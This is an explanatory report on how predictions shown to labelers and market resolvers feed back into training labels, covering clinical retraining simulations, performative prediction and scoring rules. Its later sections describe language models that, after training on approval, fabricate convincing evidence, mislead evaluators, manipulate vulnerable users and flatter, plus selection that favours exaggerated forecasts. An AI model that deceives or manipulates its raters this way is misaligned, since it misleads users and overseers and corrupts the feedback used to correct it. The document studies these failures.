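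Pressure on a journalist would be more serious. Kalshi's *TEAMOUTCOME*, the terms for a type of sports contract, ranks the sources that can be used, with leagues and other official bodies ahead of news outlets such as ESPN, the Associated Press and Reuters. If the official bodies have published nothing, a single article could determine the payout. Revisions made after the contract expires don't count, so a bettor who wants a reporter to change an article has a reason to press hard before then.

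Kalshi prohibits employees of a source agency, and anyone else who can influence the outcome, from trading on its contracts. That addresses a reporter's own financial interest, but it can't stop a stranger from bribing or threatening the reporter. Hiding the price from Kalshi's staff wouldn't help either, because they would be reading an article that had already been changed. In this evidence route, the forecast has its effect mainly through the money people have bet on it.

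### Language models as resolvers

People who test AI forecasters often use existing platforms' resolutions as labels. KalshiBench, for example, labels more than 1,500 questions with Kalshi's own resolutions. A model that answers these questions after Kalshi has resolved them can't have influenced the labels, so its scoring is offline. But Kalshi's staff may have seen the market price before resolving the questions. If this made them more likely to choose the outcome the market favored, a model whose forecasts resemble the market's would benefit, much as one parser benefited from labels made by correcting another parser's output.

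A benchmark could score open questions against the current market price instead of waiting for the outcome, but a model would then score best by predicting the price. Suppose the price is 60 cents and a model correctly believes that the chance is 90%. Its squared error against the price is 0.09 if it forecasts 90% and zero if it copies the price. Against the real outcome, the expected squared error would be 0.09 for the honest forecast and 0.18 for the copied one. If the model's 90% forecast is public and persuades traders to raise the price to 80 cents, its error against the price falls to 0.01 before the outcome is known.

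Some developers want language models to resolve questions. Kota tested three models on 1,189 KalshiBench questions, giving each the same web sources, up to ten per question, published no later than a day after the resolution date. Individually, the models matched Kalshi's answer on 81.2% to 82.4% of questions. A vote weighted by their stated confidence raised agreement to 83.4%, which still leaves an error on about one question in six.

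The combined vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies. On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence, it was right 97.9% of the time. None of the three was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so a current system would probably make fewer mistakes. Better search might also help, since some errors came from missing evidence.

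Similar models make similar mistakes, which would be a problem if one graded another. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If Llama's answers had been the labels, DeepSeek would have scored about 91% instead of 82%, even though neither model had seen the other's output. But both models were reading the same sources. A forecaster who answers before the event has different evidence, so it would probably share fewer errors with the resolver.

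Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA had settled. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases and the weakest in 71.4%. A model that repeated a mistake by UMA's voters got credit for it. The models could also search the web for information from before each decision, which might have included the market price and traders' arguments. If it did, the agreement would partly reflect models and voters following the same cues.

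### If the resolver reads the forecaster's reasoning

Kota's second experiment is relevant to cases where a resolver might see an argument as well as a number. Three models answered independently, then each read the other two's anonymized decisions and reasoning and could change its answer. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, below that of any of the models working alone.

On the 1,170 questions that both methods covered, the models that read each other's reasoning corrected 37 of the independent vote's errors but got 117 questions wrong that the vote had got right. Accuracy fell even though they corrected 18% of the vote's errors and spoiled 12% of its correct answers, because the vote had almost five times as many correct answers as errors. Kota attributes the decline to confident but mistaken arguments that led models to abandon correct answers.

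The arguments in this experiment came from other resolvers who had seen the same evidence. A forecaster's reasoning could be more useful, for instance if it mentions an official document that the resolver had missed. Human resolvers might also be harder to persuade.

But reasoning can also affect how the resolver interprets the question. Suppose that in May an AI forecaster had given the Iran contract a 90% chance of "Yes", explaining that any memorandum announcing an end to hostilities would count as a permanent peace deal. In June, a resolver who is unsure what "permanent" means reads this explanation and adopts its interpretation. The 90% alone might have made her wonder what she had overlooked, but the explanation gives her a justification for the answer that makes the forecast correct. A developer who trains the forecaster on that label may reward it for being persuasive.

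Adding more resolvers would not solve this problem if they all read the same explanation, because they could agree by following it. Annotators who saw the same suggested tags seem to have agreed in this way.

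## What repeated retraining on confirmed labels does

Developers retrain models from time to time because patients, equipment and treatments change. The new labels usually come from a period when people could see the previous version's predictions, so each new version learns partly from those predictions.

In the calculations below, each version of the model is trained only to fit the labels it gets. Optimizing a model on the labeler's verdict raises a further problem, but an early error can persist or grow without that optimization, depending mainly on how labelers respond to the predictions.

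### Errors that fade

Consider a group of similar cases that blind labelers would call positive at a rate t of 0.6. Labelers who see a prediction p move toward it by a share a of the distance:

q(p) = (1 − a)t + ap.

Suppose a is 0.4, and the first model predicts 0.9 because its training sample was unusual. The share of positive labels is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the retrained model predicts 0.72. Two more rounds give 0.648 and 0.619, and the predictions approach the true rate of 0.6. Each round leaves 40% of the previous error. If a were 0.9, the model would still predict about 0.70 after ten rounds.

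A developer who checked the first model against its own confirmed labels would compare a prediction of 0.9 with a positive rate of 0.72 and find an error of 0.18, when the true error is 0.30.

These figures assume that each version trains only on the newest labels. If the developer adds each new batch to the original data, and all batches are the same size, the predictions after rounds one, two and three are 0.81, 0.768 and 0.743. Keeping the old data slows the recovery here because the old data caused the error.

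The figures also assume that labelers' unaided judgment stays the same. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some reason to doubt this, because participants' own judgments became more biased after they had worked with a biased AI. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They adopted the AI's answer in 32.7% of the trials in which it disagreed with them, and changed their answer in 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

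If the labelers' blind rate moves a tenth of the way toward the model's prediction in every round, the model settles at about 0.64 instead of 0.6. New blind labels from the same people would not reveal the error, because their blind rate would also have reached 0.64.

### Errors that persist

If labelers defer completely, a is 1 and q(p) = p. A model that predicts 0.9 gets positive labels 90% of the time, so the retrained model predicts 0.9 again. Retraining reproduces any other starting value in the same way, which makes every value a *fixed point*. It therefore doesn't correct the first model's errors, even though each version looks perfectly calibrated against its labels. With 100 labels per round, chance would move the prediction by about 3 percentage points each time, but nothing would pull it back toward 0.6.

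Labelers rarely defer on everything. But errors can persist at much lower adoption rates when the system displays an answer instead of a probability. Suppose it displays "positive" for a group of cases whose correct label is "negative", and that each new version displays whichever answer was more common in the last set of labels. If 10% of blind labelers would have made the same mistake, and 40% of the others adopt the model's answer, the share of positive labels is

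0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%.

The next version displays "negative", which corrects the error. In a harder group, where 40% of blind labelers would have made the mistake, the share of wrong labels is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, so the next version and all later ones repeat the mistake.

Retraining therefore tends to remove mistakes that people easily spot and keep the others. In an experiment by Berzak and colleagues, students who corrected parser output adopted 32% to 39% of the parser's answers that they would otherwise have rejected. At those rates, a mistake survives if roughly a fifth to a quarter of labelers would have made it without seeing the prediction.

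A model can stabilize without being correct. In a study by Mori and colleagues, doctors reviewed the blood cell images on which the model and the label disagreed, and the process converged after five rounds of correction and retraining. By then the model's predictions presumably matched the doctors' labels on most of the disputed images, but the process would also have converged if some of those matching labels were wrong.

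### Errors that grow

Labelers may adopt a model's positive answers but not its negative ones. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues felt obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the software had marked. They mentioned no similar pressure to ignore what it had not marked.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 healthy patients, and labelers who see its flags label all 200 positive. The other 800 have negative labels. The developer retrains the model on these labels and again sets the threshold to flag 20% of patients with negative labels. The new version flags the original 200, whom it was trained to classify as positive, and 160 of the other 800. It now flags 360 of the 1,000 healthy patients, so its actual false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 36%.

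The table continues the calculation for similar groups of 1,000 patients, on the assumption that each model version trains only on the latest labels and ranks patients in the same order as the version before.

| Retrainings | True false-positive rate, all flags adopted | True false-positive rate, half of flags adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 49% | 31% |
| 3 | 59% | 32% |
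| Eventually | 100% | 33% |

When labelers reject half of the wrong flags, the rejected cases keep their negative labels. These cases count toward the 20% of negative-labeled cases that the model may flag, which stops the threshold from falling indefinitely. If labelers accepted 40% of the wrong flags, the false-positive rate would be about 29%.

AUROC stays the same throughout both columns, because the ranking of patients has not changed.

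### A simulation with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied this one-sided case in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. In the simulation, clinicians who believed a model's prediction of death gave the patient palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient died. A wrong prediction of survival did not change the outcome, because the patient got treatment and died anyway.

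That story follows the event route. But the simulation only switches labels from negative to positive, so its results apply equally to a labeler who adopts a model's positive answers. It repeats these steps:

1. The current model predicts the outcome for a new batch of patients.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who in fact survived, the label changes to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model.
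3. The model trains on the resulting labels.
4. The researchers reset the threshold so that the false-positive rate is 20% on all the data collected so far, including the altered labels.

Each retrained version of the model was tested on separate patients whose labels the model could not affect. When the people labelling fully trusted the model's predictions, the false-positive rate of a logistic regression kept rising over dozens of updates, while its AUROC stayed stable. Keeping the original decision threshold made the rise larger.

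AUROC was more informative when Adam and colleagues also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees. A forest that they updated every year did much better than one trained only on data up to 1997 when the labels were unaltered, but did worse when the labels were altered.

The updating method also mattered. The false-positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the most recent batch, and retraining on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods. The rate rose most slowly when developers kept all the data, including the original training set. Old data helped here because the model had not influenced them, although they were the problem in the calculation that started at 0.9. Earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended retraining on the past year's data because that adapted fastest to a change of record system. A developer may therefore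 have to choose between adapting quickly to real changes and limiting the influence of the model's own mistakes.

Simulated clinicians who trusted the model less considerably slowed the rise in its false-positive rate, even when their own false-positive rate was as high as the model's initial rate. Adam and colleagues then made the clinicians' trust fall as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped with one tree-based method but not with random forests. As the random forests deteriorated, their false-positive rate on the original training data fell, so the simulated clinicians trusted them more. Real clinicians would find it even harder to adjust their trust, because their records would include the altered labels.

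The paper describes this as a worst-case analysis. Most experiments suggest adoption rates far below full trust, and patients do not always die when a doctor wrongly expects them to.

### Finding and removing the altered labels

Adam and colleagues propose watching for a rise in sensitivity after a model goes into use. Each wrong flag that becomes a positive label counts as a correct detection, so sensitivity appears to improve. A change in the patients or a real improvement in the labels could also raise sensitivity, so a rise is only a reason to investigate further.

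They also tried three filters, which remove suspicious cases before each update:

- Remove every case that the model had flagged.
- Remove positive cases at random until their share is back to its original level.
- Remove the flagged cases in which the model was least confident.

Removing every flagged case was the crudest filter but worked best, nearly matching the removal of exactly the altered labels. Random removal did nearly as well. Removing low-confidence cases did worse than random removal.

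Part of the crude filter's success may be specific to these records, since removing flagged cases improved AUROC even when no labels had been altered. The filter also leaves the model with few new positive cases, all of which the previous version had missed.

### Which models deteriorate fastest

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), repeated the simulation with neural networks of different sizes. It used data on income and credit risk as well as the hospital records, and most of its experiments assumed that every false positive became a positive label.

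With an initial false-positive rate of 10%, network size made no clear difference. At 20%, large networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. The largest network had been the better model once it had enough unaltered data, but its capacity to learn subtle patterns also let it learn the wrong labels. Standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data reduced the damage substantially.

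A common way to choose a threshold is to maximize F1. On the hospital records, this gave an initial false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 cut the rate to 9%, and the model did better over the following years.

Having simulated people catch some errors worked better than raising the threshold to prevent the same number. A model with a 20% false-positive rate deteriorated less when half of its errors became labels than a model with a 10% rate did when all of its errors became labels. According to Adam and colleagues, this is because a higher threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the simulated people caught errors at random, including some made with very high confidence.

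Frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when developers kept all the earlier data. They did more harm when each update discarded the oldest data, because altered labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data.

The follow-up also tested more elaborate ways of finding the altered labels, such as checking whether the model improves when a case is left out. These methods found random labeling errors more easily than errors copied from the model, probably because copied errors fit what the model has already learned. On the credit data, no method found the copied errors better than chance. Removing every flagged case was again the most effective filter.

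Running a model silently before release cannot reveal this kind of deterioration, because hidden predictions do not affect the labels. A silent trial can measure the first version's accuracy, but not what happens when developers retrain the model on labels from people who have seen its output.

### Reports from systems in use

Day, Wieczorek and colleagues reported a label feedback loop in a working clinical laboratory system in *Clinical Chemistry* in 2026. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad write in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) that the system had influenced how people classified results, and that those classifications then became part of the retraining data, which affected how well the updated model appeared to perform. In the title of their report, Day and colleagues blame the algorithm's success for the difficulty of retraining it.

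This is good evidence that the problem occurs outside simulations. But Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad give no figures for its size, and an effect on apparent performance does not show that the updated model became worse. They suggest that developers may need independent, human-reviewed datasets to evaluate later versions.

Six of the seven people who wrote the 2026 report had earlier evaluated a Mayo Clinic system that identifies what kidney stones are made of (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release*). Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad do not name the system with the feedback loop, so it may be a different one. The kidney stone test still shows how adopting a successful model can eliminate its source of independent labels. According to Mayo Clinic Laboratories, two technologists used to review every measurement by hand. Now staff send the measurements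 to the AI, and the laboratory can release some results automatically.

If a laboratory retrained a model on results that the model had released without human review, the adoption rate for those results would be 100%, because every label would be the model's own prediction. These results would probably be the easiest cases, where the model makes few mistakes, but retraining on them could not correct any mistakes it did make.

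*AXIS* describes software that looks for crystals in images of laboratory experiments. Scientists see its scores alongside the images, and their annotations can feed later rounds of training. The developers particularly want to train on images where the software failed. But if a scientist adopts a wrong score, the image no longer looks like a failure, so the developers have less reason to select it.

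### When acting on the prediction prevents the event

Retraining causes the opposite error when clinicians prevent the outcome the model predicted. The patient had the warning signs but stayed well, so the next version of the model learns to underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

Suppose that 50% of a group of patients would deteriorate without treatment and 20% would deteriorate with it, and that clinicians treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model predicts 50%, so clinicians treat them, and 20% deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 20%, so clinicians stop treating them, and 50% deteriorate. If each version trains only on the latest outcomes, the predictions alternate between 50% and 20% and are wrong every time. As Adam and colleagues describe, Liley and colleagues (2021) analyzed mathematically how stable models are when developers keep updating them without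 accounting for the model's effect on outcomes.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

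The researchers then simulated retraining with alerts that saved 10%, 30% or 50% of the flagged patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. The 10% scenario came closest to what they had observed. At a sensitivity of 70%, the model flags 70 of every 100 such patients, and the alerts save about seven, whose labels change from positive to negative. They estimated that one retraining would change AUROC by less than 2%, but that the effects of successive retrainings would add up.

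This suggests that a single retraining of CHARTwatch would do little harm to its ranking of patients. The estimate is based on judgments about what would have happened without 100 particular alerts, and the study did not compare real versions of the model before and after retraining. A small change in AUROC also does not show how much the predicted risks themselves would fall.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome might help. This filter removes patients whose bad outcomes were prevented, but also ordinary false alarms. Every flagged patient left in the new data had a bad outcome, so the retrained model could learn to overestimate risk.

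*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) reported larger effects in simulations. A model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). These losses are not directly comparable with the CHARTwatch estimate, because specificity at a single threshold can fall substantially while AUROC barely changes.

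## Whether training rewards predictions that persuade the labeler

A model can inherit errors from confirmed labels even if training only fits it to them. Training might also favor some predictions *because* they persuade the labeler. The argument has three premises:

1. Labels respond to predictions, so q(p) rises with p.
2. Developers score the model on those labels.
3. Training can find the predictions that move the labels.

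If all three premises hold, training favors persuasive predictions over accurate ones wherever the two differ. The premise about training matters most. Labels often respond to predictions, and developers often score models on those labels, but the most common way of training a predictive model would still not favor persuasion over accuracy.

### How exaggeration can improve a score

Take the retraining example again, with a blind rate t of 0.6 and q(p) = (1 − a)t + ap, where a is how far labelers move toward the prediction. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

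L(p) = q(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − q(p))p².

Suppose a is 0.4. An honest model predicts 0.6, gets positive labels 60% of the time and has an expected score of 0.240. A model that predicts 0.8 gets positive labels 68% of the time and has an expected score of 0.232, which is the lowest and therefore best score available. That prediction is 20 percentage points above the blind rate and 12 above the rate of positive labels the model actually gets. It still scores better because it makes the labels more one-sided, and one-sided labels are easier to predict.

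For values of a below 0.5, the best-scoring prediction is

p = 1/2 + (t − 1/2)(1 − a)/(1 − 2a),

or the nearest extreme if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for t = 0.6.

| Share a | Best-scoring prediction | Brier score on confirmed labels | Brier score on blind labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.232 | 0.280 |
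| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

When a is 0.5 or higher, an extreme prediction is best for any value of t. If t is below one half, the exaggeration is toward 0 instead of 1.

### Objections about the labels

Labelers may not move far enough for the gain to matter. The gain shrinks quickly as a falls. At a = 0.1 it is about 0.0001, 1/64 of its size at a = 0.4, and sampling noise would normally hide it. Labelers might also learn to discount a model that exaggerates, which would lower a. But they would have to notice the exaggeration first, and in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, three wrong suggestions in a row did not change how annotators treated the next seven.

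This objection is strong for tasks in which labelers seldom defer, and weak for ambiguous ones. The experiments on anchoring include both kinds.

A developer can also score the model on blind labels, which are made without seeing its prediction. Even if only half of the labels are blind, the average response falls from a = 0.4 to 0.2, the best prediction drops from 0.80 to 0.63, and more than nine tenths of the gain disappears. A hospital that has only its radiologists' signed reports would have to pay for a second, blind reading.

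### Fitting stored labels

Most predictive models learn by fitting, in which the training program compares a prediction with a label already on file and moves the prediction slightly toward it. This can't change the label, so training provides no information about how a different prediction would have changed what the labeler wrote.

The slope of the expected Brier score shows what fitting leaves out:

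dL/dp = 2(p − q(p)) + a(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − q(p)) measures the gap between the prediction and the labels. The term a(1 − 2p) comes from the prediction's effect on the labels. Fitting uses only the first term, which is zero at p = 0.6, so fitting stops there. The full slope, which includes both terms, is −0.08 at that point, so a slightly higher prediction would score better.

The same holds if the labels arrive one at a time from people who have just seen the live prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program that treats each label as a constant when it updates moves, on average, toward the honest answer. Treutlein and Hudson explain this for yes-or-no questions in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They caution that, on new questions, a trained model might optimize for a different objective from the one that training rewarded.

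Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the two answers in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that result from using it, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is included. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, it is the same problem as the labeling example, with 0.6 as the stable prediction and 0.8 as the optimal one.

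Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close to each other.

When loss falls because labelers have changed their answers, the stable prediction is better than the one with the lowest loss. Much of this literature still treats the lowest loss as the goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), for instance, shows that a stable model's loss can exceed the lowest available loss by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose labelers would answer yes half the time without seeing a prediction, and seeing one moves that rate 60% of the way toward it. Repeated fitting settles on 0.5, which matches the answers labelers would give on their own but has the highest expected squared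 error of any prediction, 0.25. A prediction of 0 or 1 would change their answers and score 0.20.

A stable prediction doesn't always exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a problem where the optimal prediction is 1/2 but no prediction is stable, because outcomes jump suddenly as the prediction changes. It notes that these jumps are common when people act on a threshold. This happened at the hospital that treated patients only above a predicted risk of 30%, where the model alternated between two wrong predictions.

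### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers can select for persuasion without intending to. Suppose a hospital tries two versions of a model on separate groups of patients, and the radiologists see the predictions. On the ambiguous cases, one version predicts 0.6 and the other exaggerates, predicting 0.8. The hospital keeps whichever has the better Brier score on the confirmed labels. With enough cases, it will keep the version that exaggerates, even if the exaggeration was accidental.

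The expected difference between the two versions is 0.008, and each would need about 5,500 such cases before that difference reached two standard errors. A single small trial would therefore choose between them almost at random, though repeated selection among many versions could still gradually favor exaggeration.

If the hospital instead scores both versions on one stored set of labels, neither version can influence the labels it is scored on. Those labels may still favor the version that more closely resembles whatever model the labelers saw, as happened with the two parsers.

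In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in a simple prediction problem. A program had to predict two random quantities, both with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction was always zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next round. Programs trained by ordinary fitting did not exploit this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving programs often gave the inaccurate prediction that made later rounds easier.

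Both cases used the same performance measure and differed only in the selection step. In a simulated news service, selection also made users' interests change faster, but only among programs that were at least moderately accurate. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

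These experiments involve influence on later data, which is harder to exploit than a labeler's immediate response to a prediction. But Krueger and colleagues built their toy environments to contain an opportunity for that influence.

### Reinforcement learning on a person's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones with higher rewards. Suppose it sometimes predicts 0.6 and sometimes 0.8, each reward depends on a label from someone who has just seen that prediction, and 0.8 receives a higher reward on average. The program can learn to favor 0.8 without any representation of the labeler.

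Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this applies to policy gradients, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and to Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible prediction and picks the one with the highest estimate. It also applies to an automated search over training settings that compares settings by the total score they produce.

Reinforcement learning does not by itself reward persuading the labeler. A developer can use it to train a forecaster on questions that were resolved last year. Every forecast on a question is then scored against the same answer, so exaggeration does not increase the reward.

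| Training method | Can it find the gain? |
|---|---|
| Fitting stored labels | No, because the labels stay fixed |
| Refitting each version to new confirmed labels | No, though errors can persist or grow |
| Choosing versions by their score on one stored set | Not from a version's own influence |
| Choosing versions by confirmed accuracy in live use | Yes, but small gains need many cases |
| Reinforcement learning on stored labels | No, because the labels stay fixed |
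| Reinforcement learning on the verdict of someone who saw the output | Yes |

The argument therefore applies when a person sees and labels each trial output, but not when a model is fitted once to a fixed dataset. Developers of chat assistants often train models in a way close to the first. Developers of diagnostic software mostly fit models to stored labels, so for them trouble is more likely to come from choosing between model versions.

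### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the gain for every pattern of influence, even when the influence is weak enough that only one honest prediction exists. The guarantee behind proper scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. With the Brier score and a = 0.4, the best-scoring prediction can differ from the resulting rate of positive labels by up to 20 percentage points.

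For yes-or-no questions, some rules can make this difference as small as one likes by penalizing errors very unevenly. Such a rule might penalize a small error near 2/3 exponentially more than the same error near 1/2, and a model trained under it could be much less accurate in the range where penalties are small. With three or more possible answers, no proper rule can make the difference arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* proposes another class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a theoretical model that includes audits.

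### The 2024 experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this subject, which used written answers instead of probabilities. The experiment studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to get high scores from the second.

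In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. A person with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The reference answers came from three to five readers who had no time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and a person had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Thirty-five evaluators judged answers and ten students judged programs, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

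The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward based on judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
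|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its mistakes can't easily explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

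The trained models made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard as before, since they spent slightly more time on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

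The models were trained with an automated stand-in for the evaluators, never with the evaluators' own verdicts, but what they learned also persuaded people. Training directly on those verdicts might have had a larger effect, but the experiment did not test this. Its models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each, and its evaluators had only three minutes for a long passage.

The question task is still fairly similar to confirming a label, because the model chose one of two answers and someone who had seen its choice then decided which was right. But the model also gave an argument, so the experiment can't show how much effect the prediction alone would have had.

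### Later evidence from chat assistants

Later studies mostly concern free text, where a model can influence a reader in many more ways than by adjusting a number. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that mislead while being literally true all became more frequent. This fits the earlier result, although that result concerned whether people accepted wrong answers, not how often the model used misleading language.

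In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average could hide a similar problem among labelers. If 2% of labelers had a = 0.9 and the rest ignored predictions, the average a would be only 0.018, but a model that could tell who was labeling would do best by exaggerating only for that 2%. It is uncertain whether real people would be as easy to identify as the simulated users.

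OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial example. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting such behavior. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company launched it because it did well in comparison tests with users.

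OpenAI used people's judgments both to train the model and to choose the version it released. Several changes coincided in this update, including the effect of the chatbot's memory feature, so the case can't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Why sycophancy is only partly relevant

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. It differs from persuasion because the model fits its answer to the labeler's existing opinion instead of moving the label toward its answer. A sycophantic model can score well even if q is flat, because the labeler might have given the same mistaken label without seeing the prediction. Studies of sycophancy are therefore good evidence about whether training leads models to produce what raters reward, but not about whether predictions change labels.

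Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases such behavior. Each possible response gets a weight that grows with its reward, and training makes the high-weight responses more common. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and those responses have an average weight of 1.5, against 1 for corrections. After training, the share is

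(0.2 × 1.5) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 27%.

If training rewarded corrections more than agreement, the model would agree with mistakes less often. A model that never agreed with mistakes would not start, however large the reward, because training can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces. The same limit applies to persuasive outputs.

Researchers took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Selecting for a rater's approval therefore improved accuracy on most questions, which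 counts against the strongest form of the persuasion argument.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, find an even weaker preference for agreement in human judgments. They subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable of two responses from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

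The pull was sometimes harmful. For mistaken claims about morality and relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who judges, and under what instructions, seems to matter a good deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with automated judges. Instructing the judges to emphasize values such as empathy produced only 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructing them to play those values down.

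None of these experiments trained a model to state probabilities and then scored it on labels from people who had seen those probabilities. For such models, the case that training rewards persuasion rests on the mathematics, on simulations such as those by Krueger and colleagues, and on separate evidence that labelers move toward the predictions they are shown. The effect is plausible where a developer trains or selects models on live verdicts, but its size is unknown.

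### Telling help from persuasion

An explanation can also make a labeler more accurate, for example by pointing out a hairline fracture that a radiologist had overlooked. Rewarding such explanations in training would be useful, and they would raise the labeler's approval just as persuasion does.

Blind accuracy can distinguish a model that has become more accurate from one that has only become more persuasive, which labelers' approval can't do. It is measured against labels from people who never saw the model's output and had enough time or expertise to get the answer right.

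| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Helpful explanation | 85 | 35 | 60% | 75% |
| Persuasive explanation | 70 | 50 | 60% | 60% |

Both explanations raise approval by ten points. The helpful one also raises the share of correct verdicts, while the persuasive one raises approval of right and wrong answers by the same amount.

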